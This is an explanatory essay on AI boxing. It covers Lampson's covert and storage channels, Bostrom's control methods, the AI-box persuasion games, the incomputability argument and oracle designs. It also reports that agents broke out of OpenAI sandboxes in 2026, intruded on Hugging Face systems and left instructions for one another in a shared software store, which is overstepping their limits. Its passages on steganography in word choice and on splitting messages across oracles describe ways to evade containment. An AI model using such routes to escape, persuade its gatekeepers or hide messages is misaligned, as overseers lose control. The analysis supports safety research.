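# AI boxing: the case for containing advanced AI and the arguments against it

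## What boxing an AI means and why people propose it

AI boxing is the proposal to run a powerful AI inside an environment (the box) that limits what it can affect, learn and communicate, so that it can do no harm even if its goals are bad. Writers also call this containment or confinement. A simple box might be a computer in a locked room, with no robot arms and no network connection to the outside (an air gap). An operator would read the AI's typed answers at a single terminal. Those answers are the permitted channel, the route by which the builders intend the AI to communicate. A gatekeeper is a person who talks to the AI and can release it.

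Most of the literature concerns superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. The usual worry is that its builders may fail at alignment, the task of making an AI pursue what its developers or users intend. Boxing appears to offer protection even then, because the AI would stay confined whatever its goals were.

### The argument from containment

People often offer boxing as a reason not to fear advanced AI. At the end of the American Museum of Natural History's *2018 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate* (2018), the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson told the audience that two days earlier he had said in public that AI did not frighten him, because he could unplug an unruly machine or shoot it. He then heard a podcast guest respond to the idea that one can simply leave a dangerous AI in a box, and he was no longer reassured, because a machine much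 smarter than he was might talk him into opening the box.

The science writer Brian Clegg reviewed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and thought it paid too little attention to cutting an AI's power by hand, if necessary by shutting down the power station. The online reading-group guide *Superintelligence 13* quotes him alongside the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who regards the matter as an engineering problem and says people will change an AI's algorithms if it makes decisions that society dislikes.

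Written out in full, "we'll keep it contained" is an argument with four premises.

1. A box can stop every unintended effect of the AI on the outside world.
2. The builders can make the permitted channel safe.
3. The boxed AI remains useful enough for someone to build it.
4. Everyone able to build such an AI will keep it boxed.

If all four hold, advanced AI need not be catastrophic. This is the argument from containment, and it fails if any premise is false.

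The premises are also in tension. A sealed computer that nobody reads comes close to satisfying premises 1 and 2, but it fails premise 3 for the same reason. Longer answers or a network connection would make the system more useful and the box harder to secure. Premise 4 is often left unstated. A commentator in the forum post *Nick Bostrom’s TED talk on Superintelligence is now online* thought it the real weakness of the reassurance, because people are hurrying to build a safe AI for fear that someone else will build an unsafe one first, and a perfect box around one machine would not prevent that.

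Someone can reject the argument from containment and still want boxes, because the claim that boxes lower the risk doesn't require any of the four premises in full. That claim also supports a much weaker conclusion, since the reduced risk of catastrophe may still be high.

A box could work perfectly and still be morally wrong. At the same museum debate, an audience member asked whether unplugging a sentient machine that was trying to kill you would be murder. The physicist Max Tegmark replied that the law already lets the police stop a human attacker, and that being conscious does not entitle anyone to do as they please. His answer covers self-defence but not locking up a mind that has done nothing yet, which is closer to what boxing involves. Readers discussing *Superintelligence 14 motivation selection methods* compared such confinement to slavery.

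### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists were working on a version of premise 1 decades before superintelligence was a common topic. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs a program that belongs to someone else. The program needs the customer's data to work, but the customer wants none of that data to reach the program's owner. For example, a tax program needs to know the customer's income but should not report it to the firm that wrote the program.

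A service can harm its customer by doing the job badly or by leaking the customer's data. Wrong outputs give the customer evidence for a compensation claim, but a leak generally leaves no sign. Confinement means preventing leaks. Lampson set a demanding standard for it, requiring that any program, once confined, be unable to pass data to anyone except its caller. He accepted that many programs might stop working under this rule.

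He sorted the possible leaks into three kinds of channel.

Storage channels are places where the service can write and an outside program can read. The simplest example is a file in the owner's directory. A subtler channel uses file locks. Many systems don't allow a file to be open for reading and writing at once, so a service that can only read a file can still signal by holding it open or closing it. The owner's program tries to open the same file for writing and learns one bit from whether it succeeds. With three such files, one for the data and two to synchronize the sender and receiver, the service can transmit a stream of bits.

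Legitimate channels carry something the owner is entitled to receive. In Lampson's example, the owner must get a copy of the bill, and the service can encode the customer's data in the amount charged. A strict format for bills cuts the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but ten bits are enough to pick out one message from 1,024.

A covert channel is one that was never meant to carry information. For example, the service might alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use while another program on the same machine observes how quickly the system responds. Such a channel is noisy and may be very slow, but information theory supplies codes that get a message through reliably as long as the service has any effect on the system.

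Lampson's remedies first require that a confined program keep no memory from one call to the next. The simplest rule that then suffices is total isolation, which forbids the program to call any other program. He judged this rule impractical because even an ordinary request to the operating system counts as a call. His workable version lets the program call other programs if each is either confined too or trusted by the customer. The supervisor, the controlling part of the operating system, must be trusted.

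For legitimate and covert channels, he added the rule of masking, under which the customer determines everything the confined program puts into them. The customer computes the bill from the owner's published specifications, as with a purchase order, and the service can refuse the job. The supervisor makes the load on the machine follow a pattern the customer has specified, by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk accesses. This can be inefficient, so a customer willing to tolerate some leakage can instead limit how much information the covert channels carry.

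Lampson himself pointed out a gap in the scheme. Somebody has to list all the channels before blocking them, and he doubted that any rigorous method would find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. His own list contained only the channels he had been able to think of.

In Lampson's case, the service's human owner writes the trick into the program beforehand and collects the information it leaks. An intelligent program that wanted to get out could look for channels while it runs, including ones missing from its designers' list. It also would not need an accomplice already in place, because it could try to recruit one of the people who read its output.

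Masking also doesn't help with the channel that matters most, the AI's answers to its operator. Lampson let the service communicate freely with its caller, since the caller was the party he wanted to protect from a leak. With a boxed AI the caller is the operator, and an answer that misleads or persuades the operator may do all the damage. The operator can't work out the answer in advance, as a customer can with a bill, because they are asking the question to learn the answer. Premise 2 has to be separate from premise 1 because an AI in a box with no leaks in Lampson's sense could still do harm through the answers it is allowed to give.

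### Where boxing sits among methods of control

In chapter 9 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom placed boxing within a wider set of methods for controlling AI. He began with what economists call a principal–agent problem, which arises when one party acts on behalf of another whose interests differ. The philosopher John Danaher, explaining the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, gave the example of a buyer who hires someone to look for a house and cannot tell how hard that person has looked. A common remedy with human agents is to trust them more as they build a good record. Bostrom thought this would fail with a superintelligence, which could behave well only while it was weak. That left him with two families of methods: capability control, which limits what an AI can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants.

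Boxing is a form of capability control, and it has a physical and an informational side. Physical boxing aims to stop the AI from acting on the world except through specified outputs. The AI has no manipulators, and a metal mesh surrounds the machine to block radio signals, which a computer might generate merely by moving electrons through its circuits in particular patterns. Bostrom dwelt on this example because it is easy to miss, and he wondered how many similar holes nobody had noticed. Informational boxing restricts what the AI can send through its remaining outputs. The builders might cut it off from all networks, then limit it to plain text, then to single yes-or-no answers. These designs usually involve an oracle, an AI built only to answer questions. *Risks and Mitigation Strategies for Oracle AI* (Armstrong, 2013) describes oracles as an often-proposed solution, then examines whether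 boxing makes them safe.

Bostrom thinks that even complete isolation would not solve the problem, including for scientists who only want to study the AI. Once they look at its power consumption, its memory use or the traces it leaves after shutdown, information has left the box, and an AI that expected them to look could arrange what they would see. These are covert channels in Lampson's sense, with a human observer receiving the information.

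Three other methods share the heading of capability control.

Incentive methods give the AI reasons to cooperate whatever its final goals. Law and social pressure do this for people, but they depend on a rough balance of power. Bostrom also sketched an arrangement between an AI and its operators in which the AI values secret number sequences, or tokens, that the operators hand out one at a time and can destroy. The first token supplies 99% of all the satisfaction available to the AI, the second 99% of what is left, and so on. If an amount R is still to come, the next token is worth 0.99R and all later tokens together are worth at most 0.01R. Suppose rebellion carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token and cooperation less than 1%. Rebelling then lowers the AI's expected satisfaction by more than 0.0099R. In return, it could gain only a better chance at the remaining 0.01R, nearly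 all of which a cooperative AI expects to receive anyway. In theory, then, the AI cooperates, but in practice it might not trust its operators to hand over the tokens, and the operators might be unable to tell whether its work was any good.

Stunting restricts the AI's own faculties through slow hardware, little memory or limited data. It has to be severe enough that the AI can't overcome the handicap, but not so severe that the AI is no smarter than ordinary software. Even limited data may reveal more than the builders expect. Bostrom suggested that a superintelligence given a database on peptide chemistry might infer a good deal about human instruments and the society that made them. Danaher noticed that stunting overlaps with informational boxing, which can limit the information that reaches the AI as well as the information that leaves it.

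Tripwires are tests that shut an AI system down at signs of danger. They may monitor its behaviour, its abilities or its internal processing. One of Bostrom's examples is a fake network port connected to an off switch. He added that a tripwire achieves nothing if impatient managers restart the system after a token repair.

Motivation selection shapes the AI's goals. Builders might write the goals out, limit the AI to modest ambitions, specify a procedure for discovering suitable values, or start with a mind whose values are already acceptable and make it more intelligent. If this succeeded, even an unconfined superintelligence would be safe, which boxing cannot achieve.

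That difference explains why Bostrom treated boxing as a temporary aid. He called physical confinement "icing on the cake", useful during development but dangerous if it makes people complacent. Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015) quotes him as saying that nobody can expect to keep a superintelligent genie in its bottle "forever, or even for a short time". Boxing has a second difficulty even if that claim is too strong. *Superintelligence 13* compares capability control to slowing down AI research, because it gains time during which a less careful developer may overtake the confined system. The same guide says this may be too pessimistic, since a controlled AI might do enough useful work to help bring about a more stable situation.

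### The case for boxing

Boxing has a good deal in its favour as a partial safeguard. It does not require a solution to alignment. Builders who do not know their system's goals, or who suspect that its stated goals differ from its real ones, can still unplug its network cable. Bostrom granted that physical confinement is easy to implement, that it suits many kinds of AI, including those designed without any thought to safety, and that it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe that would not have happened anyway.

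Defenders add that containment comes in degrees. A box that holds for a year gives researchers a year to work on alignment, perhaps with the boxed system's help, whereas an unconfined AI with nearly the right goals might be disastrous from the start. A laboratory can also reduce the risk that the AI persuades someone to release it. It can train operators to recognise manipulation, rotate them so that nobody spends long with the AI, screen out people who are easily swayed, and allow only staff who cannot release the system to talk to it, so that no single person acts as gatekeeper.

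A box also lets developers test an AI before release. As Bostrom's point about good behaviour under observation implies, a clean record inside the box proves little about a capable schemer. But an attempt to use the fake network port is strong evidence of trouble, and discovering it there is far less harmful than discovering it after deployment.

A box also provides a second layer of protection. If there is a one in ten chance that an AI turns out hostile, and a one in ten chance that a hostile AI gets through the box, the combined risk is one in a hundred. The second figure is contentious. It has to be the chance of failure against an AI that is actively trying to leave, and a box's record with well-behaved systems is almost no evidence of that. Even so, the box is worth having if its failure is well short of certain, and Bostrom recommended making the AI both unable to escape and unwilling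 to try.

The most common objection to boxing compares confining a superintelligence to playing chess against a far stronger opponent. The weaker player can be confident of losing without being able to predict a single move. Defenders reply that with boxing, humans choose the rules and the starting position. A competent amateur with a king and three rooks beats a world champion who has only a king, and they argue that a well-built box gives humans a similarly decisive advantage from the start.

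This is a fair reply, and it shows that greater intelligence does not win from every position. But the amateur wins that endgame because chess has a complete list of possible moves. Lampson could not draw up such a list for a time-sharing computer in 1973. The defender has to claim that the builders of a box can draw one up for a modern data centre and its staff, or that anything they miss is too slight for the AI to use.

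## Whether a more intelligent system can be kept in

Most arguments against premise 1 give reasons to doubt that the builders of a box have thought of every move the AI could make. Some concern the AI's abilities, and others concern the people who guard it.

### Speed

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical" in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He was answering the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought people could confine superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers and use their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in their house, with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He thought the prisoners, given some years of their own time, would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free.

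At that ratio, one hour outside is a million hours inside, or about 114 years. An operator who leaves on Friday evening and returns sixty hours later gives the AI more than 6,800 years to prepare its next message.

But the operators control when the AI runs. They can halt the processor when an answer appears and restart it once they have typed the next question, so the AI can't compute while they think. They can also limit the computation it spends on each answer. Both measures reduce how much work the AI can do, but they remove most of the advantage Vinge described.

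More thinking time also can't replace missing information. A prisoner with a century to study one sentence from a guard still can't test any guess about the guard until the next sentence arrives. Vinge himself called mere speed "weak superhumanity" and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would produce any human insight. By the same reasoning, a fast mind of human quality might never find the way out of a well-built box. Vinge drew a more pessimistic conclusion, that a mind better than ours in quality would be much harder to predict than a fast one.

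### Inference from very little data

The strength of the second reply depends on how much an AI can work out from what it does see. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in his 2008 story "That Alien Message" that it could work out a great deal. In the story, a human race much cleverer than ours receives a message from the sky in small pieces, with long gaps between them. People discover that they live in a simulation run by far slower beings, learn from the message how the outside world works, and take control of it before the beings notice. Yudkowsky added that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

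The pseudonymous blogger titotal rejected the apple claim in 2023. Three frames are enough to estimate one acceleration, but countless possible laws predict that an apple speeds up steadily as it falls, and most of them are far simpler than Einstein's. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity differs from Newton's theory by less than one part in a billion. An apple filmed at thirty frames a second drops about two centimetres between the first frame and the third, so the two theories' predictions of its position differ by less than the width of an atom, which no webcam could detect.

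Yudkowsky had claimed only that general relativity would be among the hypotheses the AI was considering, perhaps ranked well below Newton's theory. That claim is harder to refute, but the ability it describes is much less useful to an AI trying to escape, which would still need data to determine which hypothesis is true.

Titotal's argument is good when applied to an AI that has seen almost no data, but few people want to build such an AI. Today's language models learn from an enormous body of human writing, which covers psychology, computer security and AI boxing itself, so they don't need to work out what their keepers are like from a few observations.

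### Leakproof boxes

In "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers discussed creating AI inside a simulated world and making that world "leakproof", with no information passing in or out. Letting information in is dangerous because an AI that learns about its makers can start to model and manipulate them.

The problem is that anyone who watches the simulated world receives information from it, and what they see may influence what they do. A box would be fully leakproof only if nobody could look into it, and then its builders would gain nothing from having made it.

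Chalmers's argument rules out a box that is both leakproof and useful. It leaves open whether a useful box must be insecure, since even a box that lets out only one bit a day counts as leaky. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy responded by proposing to regulate what gets out. But a person still has to read whatever comes through, and many critics of boxing expect that person to be the weakest part of the design.

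### The AI-box experiment

In 2002, people who favoured boxing kept telling Yudkowsky that a gatekeeper could always refuse to let the AI out, so he offered to test this. He would play the AI, one of them would play the gatekeeper, and they would talk privately by text for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper had not released him by the end, Yudkowsky would pay a small sum.

Only secrecy and the minimum time were agreed for the first two games. Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules afterwards:

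- The AI player may lie and may use any argument, but may not offer or threaten anything in the real world.
- The release must be deliberate. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words does not count, and nor does handing over a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape.
- The gatekeeper must keep talking but may resist in any way, including flat refusal and dropping out of character.
- The gatekeeper alone decides on release and cannot consult friends or demand a committee.
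- The AI player decides the result of any imagined test, so a gatekeeper who asks for a cure for cancer gets one that works.
- Neither player reveals what was said unless both agree.

Yudkowsky wanted secrecy so that nobody could read a transcript and declare that the winning argument would not have worked on them.

Yudkowsky's first gatekeeper was Nathan Russell, in March 2002, with $10 at stake. The second was David McFadzean that July, with $20 at stake. Both released him. In his later essay *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky disclosed three more games, played after people had begun offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first and lost the other two, which brought his record to three wins in five games. He then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

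Justin Corwin also played the AI in 26 games, according to the forum LessWrong, with no time limit and against people he had approached himself. Many but not all of them released him.

A player known as Tuxedage lost his first game as the AI in January 2013. Later that year he won two games, one as the gatekeeper, by keeping the AI in, and one as the AI, when a gatekeeper called SoundLogic let him out. He charged $20 to play the AI in that game, plus $40 if he won. His post *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* describes both wins and gives advice for both sides. To find out whether he had been lucky, Tuxedage then played the two highest bidders among his new challengers and lost to both. By the end of September 2013 he had won one of his four games as the AI. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is a more recent account by a losing player.

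The doubters had claimed that nothing anyone could type would persuade a determined gatekeeper. A single release refutes that claim, provided the players reported honestly. The persuader in these games was only human, so a superintelligence should do at least as well. In later comments under Tuxedage's post, SoundLogic had thought it over and no longer stood by the decision to release the AI, comparing it to a phase that had passed. A real gatekeeper who changed their mind a week later would be too late to prevent the release.

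These results don't show how often gatekeepers fail. Yudkowsky at first played only against people who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine being persuaded. His last three opponents seemed to him merely curious, and they also had far more money to lose. He did worse against them, but both conditions had changed, so it is unclear which mattered, and with only five games the difference may be chance. He called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Corwin chose his own subjects. Tuxedage believed that most AI players lose and that a gatekeeper should win by default. People may also be less likely to write up games in which the gatekeeper simply kept refusing.

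Because the winning arguments are secret, outsiders also can't tell whether they would work outside a game. A gatekeeper might let the AI out because a reported escape would make the public take AI risk more seriously, a reason that wouldn't apply if the AI were real. The essay *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* questions the results because prison guards seldom release prisoners voluntarily, even prisoners cleverer than they are. Its author doubts that Yudkowsky could talk his way out of a cell in a few hours.

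Prison guards work under safeguards that the game removes. A prison can punish a guard who frees someone, and colleagues and locked doors make escape harder. The game's rules give one person sole authority and forbid outside advice. Guards' good record is therefore a reason for a laboratory to copy the prison's arrangements, but it is little evidence about whether a lone gatekeeper can hold out. The rules also handicap the AI player, since a real AI could get out by trickery or by finding someone other than the gatekeeper to help it.

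### Measured persuasion

There is now better evidence on persuasion, although it comes from experiments on politics and charity in which nobody was guarding an AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, then rated it again. They were randomly assigned a human or an AI persuader and were not told which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Conversations with persuaders typically lasted 14 minutes.

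The AI models moved opinion further than every group of humans. They beat ordinary online workers by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants by 5.6, and elite competitive debaters by 4.6. The debaters lost even though they had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight paid hours and could win up to £1,000. Extra coaching, which included practice against the AI that had beaten them, narrowed the gap but did not close it. Among participants who began opposed to the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group.

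In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and professional canvassers by 6.6 pence.

Unlike a gatekeeper, the participants had made no commitment to resist, had no instruction to treat their partner as a possible threat, and risked almost nothing by changing their minds. Someone trained to distrust a boxed AI may be much harder to persuade. But the models were commercial ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which are far short of superintelligence, and the participants were still poor at spotting false claims. Whether they felt lied to had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

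Hackenburg and colleagues also found that limiting an AI's replies can make it less persuasive, which favours boxing. The AI models normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and that number closely predicted persuasiveness across the groups. A laboratory could impose the same limits on a boxed system. Bringing a present-day AI down to the level of an elite debater would be a real gain, but human players have also talked their way out of the box.

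When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, they found that the AI's influence on policy views had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' influence. This decline matters a great deal for an election campaign but offers a gatekeeper little protection, because opening the box takes only a moment.

### The incomputability proof

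Some critics claim that mathematics already rules out containment. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that it is impossible in principle because no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether running that program on that input will harm people.

Their proof starts from the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no general procedure can take any program and its input and always say correctly whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Now suppose somebody had a perfect harm checker, called Harm. Take any program T with input I, and write a second program with two steps:

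1. Run T on I.
2. If T stops, do something that harms humans.

Running T is harmless in itself, so the second program harms people exactly when T stops. Running Harm on the second program would therefore show whether T stops. Since T and I could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can do this, so no such checker can exist.

The proof is sound, but it concerns a checker that must give the right answer for every program, so it does not show that a particular box fails. The builders of a box have only one program to contain, and they could refuse to run anything they cannot prove harmless, even if that rules out many programs that would have done no damage. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude this approach by definition, because they count a machine as containable only if the control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and lets it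 act otherwise. A sealed box that stops everything would fail their test even though it keeps the AI in.

The proof also explicitly assumes that the superintelligence has a way to harm humans, which step 2 of the program requires and a box is meant to prevent. It treats running T as harmless because a Turing machine, the idealised computer in the proof, is isolated from the outside world. If the whole program were isolated in this way, step 2 would hurt nobody, so the theorem doesn't establish whether such isolation is achievable. If the AI talks to an operator, however, a harmful answer could serve as step 2.

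One of the authors' own examples shows that particular cases of an undecidable problem can still be solved. A busy beaver is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before stopping, and no general method can identify busy beavers. In 2016 the authors reported that about 40 candidate machines with five states remained unresolved. An online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case in 2024 with a proof checked by computer.

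The paper anticipates this kind of objection. Formal verification, which proves that software has desired properties, works only for highly restricted programs such as those used in train scheduling. The paper argues that a superintelligence meant to help with epidemics or climate change would need powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. This is a fair point about usefulness, and it bears on premise 3. The paper also grants that people run unproven software on their phones every day and are safe for practical purposes, but doubts that they could be as confident about a superintelligence. The theorem does rule out a universal screening program that would approve every safe AI and reject every dangerous one.

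### The containment failures of 2026

More recent evidence comes from boxes in actual use. In 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's training and testing environments reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as the cryptographer Matthew Green recounts in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026). Anthropic found similar incidents of its own.

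Leading AI companies ran these environments, which were sandboxes, the ordinary software version of a box. The agents inside were far from superintelligent, and they did not need to persuade a gatekeeper to let them out. Anyone who relies on premise 1 can therefore no longer assume that a competent company's normal precautions will contain even today's systems.

The people in charge made matters worse. According to Green, an internal OpenAI team noticed an agent posting to an unauthorised message board in late May and did nothing. The company acted only in early July, after the agents' traffic crashed a server. He calls even that response a temporary patch, the kind of token repair Bostrom had warned about.

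The programmer Simon Willison (2026) highlighted a passage in which Green considers agents that ran in separate sandboxes but shared a store of software. The agents could leave instructions there for one another, and those instructions changed what the recipients did. In Lampson's terms the shared store was a storage channel, and isolating the agents from one another did not help while they could all write to it.

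The agents got out of OpenAI's sandboxes through a permitted route to outside software. An air-gapped machine would not have had that route, and on a machine that shared nothing with other systems, the agents would have had nowhere to leave messages. The incidents are therefore weak evidence against these stricter boxes. They also don't show that such a box would hold, because nobody has tested one against an AI far more intelligent than its builders.

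## Designs that limit what leaves the box

Premise 2 requires the builders to make the AI's answers safe. Most attempts start with an oracle, so the builders have only one channel to guard.

### Oracles and safe questions

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined oracles, AIs that only answer questions, in "Thinking Inside the Box" (2012). An AI that acts in the world can do damage before anyone has reviewed its plans. An oracle's answer has little effect until a person reads it, and that person can check it, ask for a second opinion or do nothing.

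The paper covers three kinds of precaution. Physical precautions isolate the machine. Procedural precautions govern how people use it. Operators might reset the oracle after every question so that it can't carry a plan from one conversation to the next, or put the same question to several oracles and compare the replies. Motivational precautions shape the oracle's goals, perhaps by rewarding it for accuracy. All of these have gaps. An oracle whose only goal is accuracy has a reason to seize more computers to work on the question, or to make the world easier to predict. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that an oracle might be safer than an AI that is free to act, but could still be dangerous.

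Yampolskiy's "Leakproofing the Singularity" (2012) replied to Chalmers's idea of a leakproof box. It defined the AI confinement problem as the challenge of keeping an AI in an environment where it can exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, only with authorisation from whoever runs the confinement. The paper uses Lampson's vocabulary, but its rule is stricter because it also covers what the AI tells its operator.

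Yampolskiy's protocol restricts both sides of that conversation. Operators ask only safe questions, meaning ones that people could eventually answer without the AI, though more slowly, and whose possible consequences they already understand. The AI replies by choosing from a list of options, because it could use free text for steganography, which means hiding one message inside another. If a report contains 100 places where either of two words would do equally well, the AI can hide a 100-bit message in its choice of words.

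If people would need fifty years to find the answer themselves, they may have to act on the AI's choice without knowing whether it is right. Some answers, such as mathematical proofs, are hard to find and easy to check, but a proof is a long text with plenty of room for hidden information.

### The counterfactual oracle

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) starts from pessimistic assumptions: the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible answers would lead to its release, and release brings the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises reward will give such an answer. One of the paper's two remedies is to make sure that the reward never depends on anything a reader does.

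The counterfactual oracle works as follows:

1. The operator asks for a forecast of something measurable, and the oracle answers.
2. Usually, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero and only then shows the operator the answer.
3. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer for good. An automatic checker waits for the real outcome, scores the answer and pays the oracle.

The oracle's reward is 1_E × S(answer, outcome). E is the event that the system erases the answer before anyone reads it, 1_E is 1 if E happens and 0 otherwise, and S measures the answer's accuracy. S has to be a proper scoring rule, which means the oracle does best on average by reporting the value it expects. One such rule gives 1,000 points minus the square of the error. If a price is equally likely to end at 90 or 110, a forecast of 100 loses 100 points either way, while a forecast of 110 loses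 either nothing or 400 points, which averages 200.

Suppose a share will cost 100 if nobody reads the forecast, but a published forecast of 120 will attract buyers who push the price up to 120. An ordinary oracle is scored on what happens after publication, so a forecast of 120 earns full marks. The counterfactual oracle earns nothing when people read that forecast, even though it comes true. If the system erases one answer in a hundred, only that case affects the oracle's score, and in that case the price will be 100. A forecast of 120 would then score 600, or 6 points on average over all cases, while a forecast of 100 would score 1,000, or 10 on average, so the oracle answers 100.

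An answer that would talk its reader into opening the box also fails, because it can work only if somebody reads it, and by then the oracle has shut down without a reward. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this with two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. The reward depends only on the copy in which nobody reads the answer, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing the other.

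Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed the company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company heading for a profit of 6 would therefore make 7.8 if the oracle predicted 6. A forecast of 10.5 for that company would fulfill itself, so an oracle rewarded for accuracy after publication would have an incentive to give it. The counterfactual network learned only from forecasts that were erased before anyone read them. Its error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on published ones. The experiment illustrates the incentive but doesn't test whether the design prevents manipulation, because the network could only output a number.

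The design works only if the oracle cares only about its reward for the current question and cannot corrupt the automatic checker. After an erasure, nobody may ask a second oracle the same question and read its answer. The first oracle might foresee this and predict a world in which people have read the second oracle's forecast, when the operator asked about a world in which nobody reads a forecast.

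It also can't handle many kinds of questions. The checker has to be able to mark the answer, which excludes "Is this argument sound?" and most requests for a design. An oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment will work only if someone tests the treatment when the answer is erased. And it can't forecast what will happen once people have read its forecast, as in the example of the company with a profit of 7.8.

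That last limitation is sometimes an advantage. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that anyone who asks about future risks wants to use the prediction to stop it from coming true. It proposes a variant in which erasure happens only in the imagined world that the AI uses for planning. Operators would not have to discard real answers, but the forecasts would be only as good as the model of that world.

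A more basic objection is that the design depends on the AI's goals, whereas boxing was supposed to work regardless of them. The design is safe only if the AI pursues the reward its builders defined. If training has given it some other goal that release would serve, a reward of zero won't deter it, and it can write whatever it likes to its reader.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits the answers themselves. The builders list answers that they think could not lead to the AI's release, and the oracle picks one. In the extreme case it can only say yes or no. If the builders want more general answers, they can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

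A choice from eight options carries three bits, because 2³ = 8. That is far too little for an argument or a computer virus, whatever the AI's goals. But a thousand such answers carry 3,000 bits, enough for about 375 characters of ordinary computer text. An oracle that plans across many questions could spell out a message one harmless answer at a time. The design therefore requires the oracle to care only about its reward for the current answer, so safety again depends partly on the oracle's goals.

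Splitting an answer between several oracles can still let a dangerous message out. Suppose the builders trust messages of at most five bits, but a question has 1,024 possible answers, which need ten bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If nobody can check the first half until both have arrived, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both benefit when a reader combines the halves. To prevent this, the builders have to check the first answer, reward that oracle and shut it down before they start the next.

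In this design people read every answer, and the reward depends on what happens afterwards. If the oracle picks which of eight shares will do best over the next week, its reward might range from 1 for picking the best performer to 0 for picking the worst. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that such questions work well only if the answer doesn't change which option is best. If investors rush to buy whichever share the oracle names, the oracle could make almost any of the eight the winner with a three-bit answer. A short answer can also do harm without releasing the AI, for example if the question is which of eight banks will fail.

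The low-bandwidth oracle can handle some questions that the counterfactual one can't, because people can judge the results themselves. For example, a funder choosing between research projects could fund the oracle's choice and another picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The design can't produce an explanation, a computer program or anything else too long for its list of answers, unless people can split the task into small pieces and check each piece before asking for the next.

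### A reward that ends at the door

Researchers often want those longer answers. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposed a design that allows ordinary conversation. Its agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and every remaining reward in that episode is zero.

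BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise reward in the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then all its rewards for the episode are final. A plan to gain power outside would therefore earn it no reward, even if it knew how to carry one out. The protection doesn't depend on keeping the agent ignorant of the outside world. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), which uses the same room and door, accepts that an advanced agent would infer that an outside world exists.

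Cohen and colleagues found a gap in their own argument. BoMAI has to learn how its rewards work, and two theories fit its experience equally well. The first is that its reward is whatever the operator gives, and the second is that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds. An agent that believed the second theory might persuade the operator to start something outside the box that would later alter that memory.

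Cohen and colleagues' solution is to make BoMAI favour theories that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. Before it has any evidence, BoMAI multiplies a theory's weight by a number β, between 0 and 1, for every unit of memory the theory uses. With β at one half, a theory that needs ten extra units starts with 1/1,024 as much weight. They assume that tracking the outside world as well as the room takes more memory than tracking the room alone. From this, they prove that BoMAI will eventually use only theories in which outside events can't affect its current rewards, with a probability that approaches 1 as β approaches 0. They also prove that it will eventually earn at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some early episodes.

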